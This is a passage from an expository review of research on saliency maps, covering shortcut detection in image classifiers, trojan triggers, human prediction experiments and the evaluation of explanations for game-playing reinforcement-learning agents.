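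The ratio was around 2 on watermarked photographs and around 1 on the same photographs without the watermark, whichever version the network had trained on. The table gives the share of the variation in the ratio that each factor explains (R²) in the confounded and balanced networks.

| Method | Watermark present in the test image | Watermark's role in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
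| Integrated Gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 70% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 67% | 3% |
| Edge filter (no network) | 39% | 0% |
| Raw pixel values (no network) | 51% | 0% |

With the third group of networks included, the presence of the watermark explains between 45% and 67% of the variation, and the training version explains between 8% and 31%. Training has a larger effect than it does without this group, but this doesn't help someone looking for shortcuts, because the watermark received the most attribution in the networks trained without watermarks.

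Two further experiments suggest that the image itself is the cause. In one, the researchers reversed the brightness values, so that 1 meant dark and 0 meant bright. The pictures looked the same and the networks did equally well, but Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark less attribution than the same area in images without it. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark, as an edge filter does.

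In the other experiment, networks learned to separate animals from vehicles in photographs, and for some networks the overall lightness of a photograph was a clue to the answer. The AUROC of those networks fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when the clue became useless. Four of the five methods gave lightness more attribution in brighter photographs and less in darker ones, whether or not the network had learned to use it. The fifth, deconvolution, reacted to altered lightness only in the networks for which lightness had been a clue.

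#### Suppressors

A map can also highlight a watermark because the network uses it for a legitimate purpose. Suppose a network measures brightness at point A on the animal's fur and point B on the empty background. Fur brightness is 3 for dogs and 1 for cats. A watermark that is equally common on dogs and cats adds 2 to the brightness at both points.

| Photograph | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
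| Dog, no watermark | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cat, no watermark | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog, watermark | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Cat, watermark | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The best network subtracts B from A, because A − B is always 3 for a dog and 1 for a cat. A alone can't separate a plain dog from a watermarked cat, since both give 3. B is 2 for half of the dogs and half of the cats, so it gives no information about the animal by itself. B is a suppressor, a feature that carries no information about the answer but helps remove noise from a feature that does.

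The gradient of A − B is 1 for A and −1 for B, so a map of absolute values shows them as equally important. For the watermarked dog, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 5 to A and −2 to B. Both maps are accurate about the network. Setting B to 0 for the watermarked cat raises the output from 1 to 3, and the network then classifies the cat as a dog. But an engineer would be wrong to read the bright patch at B as a shortcut, and a network changed to ignore B would do worse.

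Removing the whole watermark distinguishes the two cases. In this example, removing it lowers A and B together and leaves the output unchanged, whereas the score would change if the network used the watermark as evidence for "dog". Lapuschkin and colleagues' edits with the tag are convincing because they were this kind of test.

Clark and colleagues considered whether suppression could explain their own results. Training could have taught the balanced networks to subtract the watermark, but not the networks that had never seen one. If suppression were the explanation, attribution should therefore have been higher in the balanced networks, but they found that it was lower.

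#### How far the result reaches

The study discarded the signs of the attributions, a practice Sundararajan and Taly objected to in 2018. In a map of the "dog" score, a watermark that serves as evidence for "dog" should count in favour, while B in the example counts against. Signed maps might therefore have separated some of the networks, but they could not do so in general, because a shortcut for "cat" would also count against "dog".

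The choice of methods also matters. Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε tend to scale attributions by pixel values, so it is not surprising that they favor large numbers. Sarpong and Commey list deconvolution among the methods that fail the weight test. The five methods did not include occlusion, or the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which both passed that test.

The confounded networks relied only partly on the watermark, as their AUROC of 0.86 without it shows, so there was less reliance for their maps to show than in a network that used nothing else. The presence of the watermark already explained 61% to 70% of the variation, so its role in training could have explained at most 30% to 39%. Even against that ceiling, the 2% or 3% it did explain is very little. The average difference went in the right direction for every method, but it is far too small for someone with a single network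 and a handful of maps to notice. Clark and colleagues tested one standard type of convolutional network on two yes-or-no tasks, so the question remains open for larger networks and other kinds of image.

### Planted shortcuts that maps do and don't expose

In other experiments, maps have highlighted a planted cue. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) put a red patch on 90% of the cats and a blue patch on 90% of the dogs in a training set. The trained network was right on 96.5% of similar images, but on only 54% once the patch colours were random. They report that gradient saliency maps identified the patch. So did their own method, which sorts the network's activations at several layers into groups and records which groups each image passes through. One sequence of groups contained 4,578 images, of which 4,576 had a blue patch, so a person can learn from it that the colour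 matters, which a bright square on a saliency map doesn't show.

A coloured square is also one of the most eye-catching things in such a picture, so a map might highlight it whatever the network had learned. Yona and Greenfeld's pairs of photographs are better evidence for the maps, because the trained network's maps left out a baboon even though it is at least as eye-catching as an espresso.

In both of these experiments the researchers knew where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the user does not. They trained networks to estimate a patient's age group from a hand X-ray, and added a hospital tag to the images of all children before puberty. They ran similar experiments with knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. They counted a network as relying on the tag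 if adding it switched the answer to the tagged class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

For the networks that relied on the tag, the maps of tagged images highlighted it. On a similarity scale where 1 means a map matches the tag's location perfectly, the four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for these networks on the hand X-rays, but between 0.46 and 0.61 for the normal networks. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71). When the shortcut was a blurred background instead of a tag, none of the methods detected it reliably.

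The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating of the faulty classifier was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The median for a normal classifier was 4 with or without the maps. The maps seem to have made people a little more wary of the faulty classifier, but not enough to reject it. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had been warned about shortcuts and was shown scores for named concepts instead of maps.

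*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations of models that have learned a shortcut with explanations of models that have not. This can show that the explanations contain a trace of the shortcut, but an engineer with one suspect network usually has no version without the shortcut to compare it with.

#### Trojans

A trojan is a hidden rule that someone plants in a network so that a particular trigger in an image produces a particular wrong answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve trojans. One made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time when a smiley emoji appeared anywhere in the picture. The emoji causes the answer, so a good saliency map for "bullfrog" should be bright over the emoji, and the researchers know exactly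 which pixels it covers.

Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on two networks, using 100 images that contained such triggers. They measured how well each map matched the trigger's location and compared the results with those of an edge detector. Only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently. The plain gradient and four other methods did somewhat better on average, and the rest did not. Occlusion suits this task because the trigger is a single patch of moderate size with no backup elsewhere in the image. Casper and colleagues caution that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones and sets of features.

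Even this test favors the maps, because the user already has pictures that contain the trigger. An engineer who had never thought of putting an emoji in a photograph would have no such picture to map. Casper and colleagues had more success with methods that generate new images to make the network give a chosen answer, which can reveal a trigger without an example of it. In a follow-up competition, *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), the entry that set a new record on the benchmark also generated images.

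### Medical images and experts' annotations

Nobody knows which features most networks use, so researchers judge saliency maps indirectly. They may delete the highlighted pixels and measure how fast the network's score falls, or insert them into a blurred image and measure how fast it rises. According to *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025), methods that do well on one of these measures often do poorly on the other. In *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) conclude from their experiments that existing evaluations rest on unstated assumptions and do not allow a fair comparison. They also found that the maps contain too little information to explain a network's accuracy, how its classes relate to one another, or what happens when someone modifies the image.

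In medicine, the usual substitute for ground truth is an expert's annotation of the diseased area, and saliency maps agree with it only moderately. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* cites a 2024 study by Cerekci and colleagues in which the best method reached 41% accuracy at highlighting the regions that matter for the diagnosis.

For a doctor who wants the software to point at a tumour, agreement between its saliency maps and a radiologist's marks directly measures how well it works. Agreement is a much weaker test of whether the maps explain the network. Suppose a network estimates a child's age from a hospital tag in the corner of the X-ray. A faithful map would highlight the tag and score badly against a radiologist's marks on the bones, while a method that highlights bones in every X-ray would score well and hide the problem. Low agreement may therefore mean that the map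 is wrong about the network, or that the map is right and the network is using something it shouldn't.

High agreement is also ambiguous. Clark and colleagues point out that brain lesions in MRI scans and cancerous cells in microscope images often stand out from the surrounding tissue, so a method that favours conspicuous structures may find them regardless of what the network does. They suggest benchmarks in which the informative feature blends into its surroundings.

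Some shortcuts aren't confined to one part of an image, so an expert can't mark where they are. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. The scanner may affect the whole image, and a map that spreads a little attribution everywhere gives a radiologist no reason to suspect the scanner. Comparing the network's accuracy on scans from different machines would be a more direct check.

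## What people can predict from saliency maps

Even an accurate saliency map is of little use to people who can't use it to predict how the network will behave. If a deep explanation answers many questions about what would have happened if things had been different, we can test what people have learned by giving them new inputs and asking what the network will do. For example, someone who understands that a classifier treats snow as a sign of a wolf can predict that it will label a husky in the snow "wolf". Merely finding the map convincing doesn't enable someone to make that prediction.

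*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as the degree to which people can correctly predict a model's outputs when they have its explanations. A test of simulatability is fair only if people can't pass it without using the explanations. A person who knows birds will correctly predict most answers of a good bird classifier without learning anything about it. Researchers therefore include many images that the network gets wrong, and compare people's predictions with the network's answers, not the true ones. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) points out that a participant can identify a bird correctly and still fail to predict the network's mistake.

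The explanation should also be hidden during the test, because it might give the answer away. If a "map" spelled out the network's label, people could predict the label perfectly without learning how the network works. Tests with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models instead of people, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that these models can make predictions without relying on the explanations.

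### Cats, horses and new photographs

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs. For each one, participants saw 12 similar training photographs with the network's answers, which were six correct detections, three missed animals and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps for these examples, but nobody saw a map of the new photograph.

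People with the maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.045), and neither group did well. The network had reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, six times correctly and four times wrongly, so anyone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%. People could have guessed this strategy from the examples, since the network had reported the animal in nine of the 12.

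Participants expected the network to be correct in 67.3% of cases, but it was correct in only 42.9%. Their predictions were right for 79.4% of the correct detections, but for only 46.9% of the false alarms and 36.7% of the missed animals. The researchers had chosen hard cases, with many errors and no photographs with very high or very low scores, but people checking a network most need an explanation when the case is hard.

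The maps did change what people noticed. Participants listed features they thought the network was sensitive to. Among people who had maps, 83.9% of the listed features were things a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or the animal's outline. The figure was 54.6% among people without maps, who mentioned colour and background more often. This shift helps only if the network relies on ears and legs. If it relies on contrast or lighting, which no single patch of an image contains, the maps may have drawn attention away from the right answer.

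Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that noticing a feature wasn't enough to predict the network's output because a map covers only one photograph. Someone who sees that a horse's legs are highlighted still has to guess how the network will respond to legs at a different angle, and how far the score would fall if a fence hid them. Maps were especially unhelpful when the network had missed an animal, because they highlighted very little. A network may miss a cat because it detected no ears, but the map can't highlight ears that the network didn't detect.

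### Wolves, leaves and foxes

The largest of these experiments found a much clearer benefit, though not for every task. For *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Most groups also saw maps while studying, with one method per group. One group had no maps, and another had maps of whatever stood out visually in the image, made without reference to the network. Nobody saw maps while making predictions.

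There were three tasks. In the first, a classifier told huskies from wolves by whether the background was snow or grass. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that an untrained person can't separate by shape. In the third, a standard network often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the first and third tasks, the network was wrong about half of the images shown, so recognising the animal didn't help people predict its answer. The table gives the average share of correct predictions over the three tests, and an asterisk marks methods that were significantly better than no map.

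| Maps seen while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Visually striking areas (no network) | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85%* | 60% |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 83%* | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74%* | 85%* | 56% |
| Occlusion | 75%* | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82%* | 83% | 54% |

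Grad-CAM raised the share of correct predictions about the husky classifier from 62% to 82%, the strongest evidence in these studies that people can learn a rule from maps. Its coarse patches are probably good enough for this, since the viewer only has to see that the bright area is the ground, not the dog. No method helped with the foxes.

Colin and colleagues found that saliency maps helped less when the highlighted areas looked more alike in the two classes, which fit the maps' failure on the foxes. The visual complexity of the maps didn't explain the failure, and neither did their faithfulness, which the researchers measured by deleting the highlighted pixels. The maps were no less faithful for the foxes than for the other tasks, and across the tasks where maps did help, the more faithful methods tended if anything to be less useful.

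They interpret the results to mean that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. A viewer can easily name the difference if the bright area is snow in one picture and grass in another, but if it is an ear in both, the viewer doesn't know whether the network responds to the ear's width, tip or colour. This is plausible, and it matches the complaint that saliency maps leave people to supply the rule themselves. But with only three tasks, anything else unusual about the foxes could also explain the results.

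### Examples and concepts

In both experiments, the participants without maps still saw example images with the network's answers, so the results measure what maps add to examples. In the leaf task, the group without maps learned from the examples alone, improving from 70% in the first test to 79% in the third. No group in either experiment received a written rule instead of maps, so the results can't show whether a rule such as "it looks for snow" would have worked better.

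*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) compares concept explanations with and without saliency maps. Experts who could see the concepts and intervene on them completed 75% of the task correctly, compared with 81.7% for those who also had maps. The sample was too small for a firm conclusion (p = 0.09). The experiment measured how well people and the model performed together, and they can perform well even if the person can't predict what the model will do.

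Concept explanations can also fail. Colin and colleagues cite a study on artificial images in which neither concepts nor counterfactual examples helped people identify the features a classifier relied on.

### When the measures disagree

Judging maps with a formula, or asking people whether they like them, would take much less work than a prediction test if either gave the same results. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared all three approaches in an experiment with 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Each participant saw maps from only one method, either Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME, which hides pieces of an image and highlights those that affect the output most.

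For each of 12 classes, participants looked at three photographs with maps. They estimated what percentage of that class the network would classify correctly, and predicted whether it would be right about each of six more photographs. Afterwards they rated their trust and satisfaction. The researchers also scored the maps with seven mathematical metrics of faithfulness, simplicity, stability and overlap with the object.

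| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18 | 20 | 21 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Satisfaction with the maps (1 to 5) | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Metrics on which the method came first | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The measures gave conflicting results. People felt the same about all three kinds of map. They estimated accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM than with the other two, and made better predictions for single photographs with it than with LIME. Guided backpropagation scored best on the metrics, even though it had failed the weight test.

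Kares and colleagues also tested whether people estimated accuracy better when the maps scored better on a metric. The results were mixed. For example, people using Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation made better estimates when the maps overlapped more with the object, but people using Grad-CAM or LIME made better estimates when the maps were less stable under small changes to the image, which counts as a worse score. These associations rest on only 12 classes, so a few unusual classes could have produced them, but they give no reason to replace tests on people with a metric.

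Grad-CAM's lead may be partly due to presentation, since its colours lay over a clearly visible photograph and the other maps did not, although every participant could see the original just above. The experiment also had no group without maps, so it can rank the three methods but can't show that any of them helped.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In that experiment, people rated their satisfaction at about 4 out of 5 but got almost four in ten of their predictions wrong. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had already described a similar gap between felt and actual understanding in 2002, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises their procedure. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered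 a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

People claimed to understand something better before they had to explain it than afterwards. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as the names of capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Another suggested cause is that being able to name a system's main parts feels like knowing how it works. Saliency maps seem likely to encourage this second mistake, because anyone can name the ears and legs they highlight.

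In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion in people who had used attribution explanations. They used loan applications rather than images. Participants saw a table of 16 applications, each with a model's estimate of the default risk. The model used seven features, and the colour of each feature's cell showed its SHAP value, red if the feature raised the estimated risk and blue if it lowered it. Forty people took part with a moderator present and 107 alone online.

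To measure how much people felt their understanding drop, the researchers had everyone rate themselves on the same scale after every stage. A 1 meant they could name the features the model used, a 4 meant they also knew the features' relative importance, and a 7 meant they also knew how much each value counted and how the features interacted.

| Rating given after | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
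| Studying the predictions without explanations | (not included) | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the correct answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Average confidence fell by 0.87 points from the second stage to the last among participants with a moderator, and by 1.11 among those online. The online participants ended up less confident than before they saw any explanations. Participants had learned something about the model, but much less than they thought. The two groups averaged 2.85 and 2.66 correct answers on the eight prediction questions, where guessing would give 1.86.

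The final drop came just after people learned their scores, and disappointment may explain part of it. The drop after writing with a moderator present is harder to explain this way, because nobody had told those participants that they were wrong. Participants who worked alone spent less time writing, and their ratings hardly changed. The experiment doesn't establish how much of the illusion came from the SHAP colours, since online participants already rated themselves above the middle of the scale without them. It is also unclear whether coloured photographs produce an illusion of the same size.

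Six participants thought aloud, and their comments show how the errors arose. They inferred short rules from a few colourful cells, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and missed that another feature, such as gender, also mattered. The explanation of each loan was correct, but people couldn't tell how far it applied to other loans.

Researchers still use ratings alone. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave them enough information to understand a model's decision and whether they trusted its classification. Such ratings can show which maps people prefer, but given Chromik and colleagues' results, they are poor evidence that anyone could predict what the model will do.

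### Predicting a game-playing agent

Prediction is also a natural test of saliency maps for game-playing agents, since people can watch a game, pause it and guess the next move. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants judged whether object saliency maps matched a clip of Pacman. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second. But people can match a map to a clip by checking where the objects are, without knowing why the agent moves as it does.

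Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared maps with a different kind of explanation. They built a simple strategy game in which an agent's tank sits between four objects, such as forts, towns and other tanks, and has to attack one. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses them for damage to itself or its friends. It had learned a separate estimate of future reward for each of six types of event, such as destroying an enemy fort, and it chose the action with the highest total:

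Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the action and c is the type of reward. In this method, called reward decomposition, a bar chart of the six estimates for each action shows the gains and losses the agent predicts from attacking each object. The saliency maps showed how much each estimate changed when the researchers altered an object, for example by changing its health or turning a friend into an enemy.

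The 124 participants were students with no training in AI. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack before seeing its choice and any explanation their group received. The groups with explanations could therefore do better than the group without them only by applying what they had learned from earlier decisions to new ones.

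No group was consistently the best, and none improved over the session. The results depended on the situation:

- **No explanation:** At least 75% of this group predicted correctly at four easy decisions. The group also did best at three others, where a simple guess such as "it attacks the weakest enemy" was enough.
- **Reward bars:** Both groups with bars did better than both groups without them at the three decisions that involved an enemy tank. The agent cared little about tanks if it could attack something else, and the bars showed how few points it expected from them. But everyone who had only the bars was wrong at a decision where the agent's own health seems to have been important.
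- **Maps:** People who saw only maps had no comparable advantage at any kind of decision. Like the group without explanations, they often expected the agent to protect its friends from the tank.
- **Both:** Some people combined the bars and maps to get that decision about the agent's health right, but the group still did no better there than guessing. It came last at the three decisions where people without explanations came first.

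The explanations had a clearer effect on how people described the agent at the end. Participants who had seen both saliency maps and reward bars described its strategy significantly better than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005). The bars also had a significant effect across the groups (p = 0.012), while the effect of the maps was weaker (p = 0.086). Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed a flaw in the agent: it expected penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking enemies. Fifteen noticed that it behaved differently when close to dying. Ten of them had seen maps, but so had about half of all participants, so this could easily be chance.

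The bars suit questions like "why this object rather than that one?" because people can compare the expected gains and losses side by side. A map shows that an object's health matters to an estimate, but not whether more health would make the agent more or less likely to attack it. But in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals* (2020), a longer account of the experiment, participants who saw the bars reported a significantly higher mental load than those who saw only maps. Participants who saw both maps and bars ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

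## Saliency maps for agents that act over time

People who watch an agent usually want an explanation for a stretch of behaviour, such as why a submarine surfaced or why a car waited at a junction, but a saliency map covers only a single moment. In Saulières's survey of research on explaining agents, 176 works explain an agent's policy, 90 explain single actions, and only 13 explain a sequence of actions. Saulières suspects that this gap comes from research on classifiers, where an explanation usually concerns either one decision or the whole model.

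### What one frame leaves out

An agent that learns from rewards chooses its actions for what they lead to. If Q(s, a) is the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s, then

Q(s, a) = reward now + γ × (reward expected from the next situation on)

where γ is usually a little below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The reason for an action often lies in the second term, which concerns things that haven't happened yet. A map can colour only what is already on the screen.

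Suppose two agents tend to turn left at a fork when a lamp is lit. The first learned this in a maze where a lit lamp meant a prize worth 5 points on the left. The second learned it in a maze where a lit lamp meant a trap on the right that cost 5 points. If x is the brightness of the lamp, from 0 to 1, the first agent's estimates for left and right are 5x and 0, and the second agent's are 0 and −5x. A common way of turning such estimates into probabilities uses only the difference between them, so both agents go left with probability

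1 / (1 + e⁻⁵ˣ)

which is 50% when the lamp is off and over 99% when it is fully lit. Every saliency map of these probabilities is the same for both agents. No other test of how the probabilities depend on the lamp could separate the agents either, because both compute the same function. To find out what the turn is for, someone has to look at the rewards in training or at the separate estimates. A map of the estimate for "left" would highlight the lamp only for the first agent, and a map for "right" only for the second. Even these maps wouldn't show that the lamp stands for a prize or a trap, which is the kind of information that reward bars give.

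Memory adds another difficulty. If the lamp goes out before the agent reaches the fork, an agent with memory can still turn left, but the frame at the fork contains no lit lamp to highlight. Researchers can carry the gradient back to earlier frames and draw a map for each, but a viewer then has to find the frame that mattered among possibly hundreds. One of the 13 works on sequences addresses a related problem by training a model to predict the final reward from a whole game, then marking the moments in a lost game of Pong that contributed most to the defeat.

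A saliency map also can't show whether an agent is following a plan or a habit. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that the maps for their Pong agent highlighted little besides its own paddle, and concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that reliably beat this opponent. But an agent that worked out each shot afresh would also need its paddle's position. A better test would be to deflect the ball halfway through the series and see whether the agent adjusts. Researchers have to look for any plan in the network's activations.

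### Forty-six claims and three experiments

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen examined how researchers had used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. They reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to support claims about agents' behaviour, with 46 such claims in total. In all 46, researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three of the claims had further experimental support.

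Many of the explanations describe the agent as if it had thoughts and feelings. In the racing game Enduro, the bright area moved from the cars to the mileage counter when the agent had nearly reached its target, and the researchers wrote that "the agent celebrates in advance". In Seaquest, a submarine game, another team wrote that the agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could show such a claim to be false.

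The three exceptions show that doing better can take little work. One team suspected that their Ms Pacman agent had memorised a route, so they placed an extra pellet right beside the route. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its old moves. The same team turned the formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down, and their agent for that game kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear the ships. Another team suspected that a Seaquest agent hadn't learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They let it play several games, and it mostly died of suffocation.

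Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim in the same form:

{concepts X} are salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For the Breakout tunnel, X is the bricks, R is the ability to identify a partly finished tunnel, and B is moving the paddle so that the ball flies towards the tunnel. Writing the claim this way shows that the map supports only the first part. The rest can be tested by changing the bricks and seeing whether it still holds.

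Researchers should test a claim based on a saliency map by changing the game rather than the pixels. Blurring or masking part of a frame produces an image that the game could never display, and it may leave what the claim is about unchanged, since blurring a tunnel doesn't remove it from the game. Atrey and colleagues therefore used ToyBox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object and then draws the frame. Even then, a change can affect more than intended, which Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention. For example, moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy.

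### A tunnel, a score and some enemies

They tested three claims on agents that they had trained for 40 million steps, using gradient, perturbation and object saliency maps.

The first claim was that a Breakout agent aims at tunnels. Shifting the bricks to the right made the tunnel more salient, and shifting them to the left made it less salient. Because the paddle had been on the right, the researchers also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but this did not restore the saliency pattern. Neither did mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together. The tunnel's saliency therefore depended on its position, and the general claim about tunnels is false or at least unsupported. The agent may still aim at tunnels on one side of the wall, but the experiment can't settle this because it measured saliency and not where the ball went. Counting the shots that entered the moved tunnel would have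 tested the behaviour itself.

The second claim came from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player. One possible reason is that the agent used the score to guide its route, since the game is deterministic and the same score tends to come up at the same place. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and compared each altered game with the original over 1,000 time steps. The table gives the correlation between the change in the agent's reward and the change in the saliency of the score.

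| Displayed score | Object saliency | Perturbation saliency | Gradient saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | (not reported) |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The changes affected the agent's play to different degrees, typically by causing it to die early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its original course. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The maps correctly showed that the agent depended on the displayed score. But the score was about equally bright whether the agent was playing well or badly, so nobody could have learned from the maps how a different score would affect its play.

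The third claim was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies, which appeared brighter on the saliency maps than distant ones. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, object saliency had no consistent relation to distance across the five enemies. In perturbation maps, nearer enemies tended to be slightly brighter, and the correlations between distance and saliency were between −0.19 and −0.32. Atrey and colleagues then moved the enemies closer or farther away. For object saliency, the correlations were now between −0.06 and 0.04. For perturbation saliency, only one of the five enemies showed a detectable effect, a weak one (−0.13). Something else that varies with distance during play probably produced most of the original pattern.

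Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring, not explaining. Their evidence shows that a claim can look obvious in the maps and still fail the first direct test. It can't show how often such claims are wrong, because it comes from two games and one kind of agent, which they chose arbitrarily. They also warn that repeatedly changing a game would not work well with agents that have memory, because they may remember the earlier changes.

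### From pictures to profiles

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, accept much of this criticism and try to make the maps more useful. They replace the picture with a short list of numbers, one for each object:

h(o) = average over frames of the total saliency of the pixels in object o

They call the result an attention profile, although it comes from saliency maps rather than attention weights inside the network. They compute it on the same 50 frames at every stage of training and for every agent they compare. Because the images are the same, any change in the profile must come from the network's weights, which removes much of the ambiguity about edges and bright objects. They then compare agents that differ in a known way, test whether differences in the profiles match differences in behaviour, and repeat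 the main results with other kinds of saliency map.

In their first study, Beylier and colleagues trained agents on four Atari games with four learning algorithms, ten agents for each combination. In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for those trained with A2C and PPO. This difference could not have been inferred from the scores, since QR-DQN, A2C and PPO agents all reached about 400 points (DQN agents reached about 200). But when the bricks changed colour, DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the wall and the score display had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

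To look for the cause, Beylier and colleagues greatly reduced the store of past experiences that DQN and QR-DQN repeatedly learn from. The share of saliency on the bricks fell from about 60% to about 25%, and the DQN agents coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was less clear for QR-DQN, and these results average only three agents per setting. Still, an account that connects a training choice to a weakness in the finished agent is deeper than a heat map of one frame because, like the broader explanation of the tench classifier, it turns a background condition into a variable.

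In the second study, Beylier and colleagues varied the reward, using a version of Pong with a second ball. In one variant this ball earned nothing, and in another the agent gained a point for hitting it and lost one for missing it. Agents had more saliency on the second ball than on the original when the second ball was rewarded, and less when it wasn't. On a scale from 0 (the two groups' saliency profiles are mixed together) to 1 (they are completely separate), the separation across 100 agents was 0.97. In 100 trials in which an agent could reach only one of the balls, it usually went for the one with more saliency, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference.

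Agents in the unrewarded variant still had some saliency on the useless ball and sometimes went after it, which the game score alone might not have revealed. However, besides the reward, the variants differed in whether the second ball bounced off the opponent's paddle or passed through it, which may also have affected how closely the agents had to follow that ball.

The third study used a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. In one task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour of a display. Agents had more saliency on information about the arm's position than on vision, and Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had simply learned where the buttons were. They trained ten new agents with buttons that shifted by up to 10 cm, and these agents had significantly more saliency on the buttons (p = 0.009). Gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction,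 but it was inconclusive.

This is the weakest of the three results. The agents with moving buttons had barely learned the task, with an average score of −4.5 against 76.4 for the others, so the two groups also differed in whether they could do the task. Moving the buttons for the agents trained with fixed ones would have shown directly whether they were reaching from memory.

#### What the profiles improve

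A profile does better than a single map on the checklist for depth. Its variables are objects instead of pixels, and it averages over many frames. The behavioural tests give some evidence of its accuracy, which most of the 46 claims lacked. A profile also gives us a clear contrast, though between agents rather than actions. We can explain why one agent failed when the bricks changed colour and another didn't, but not why an agent moved left rather than right.

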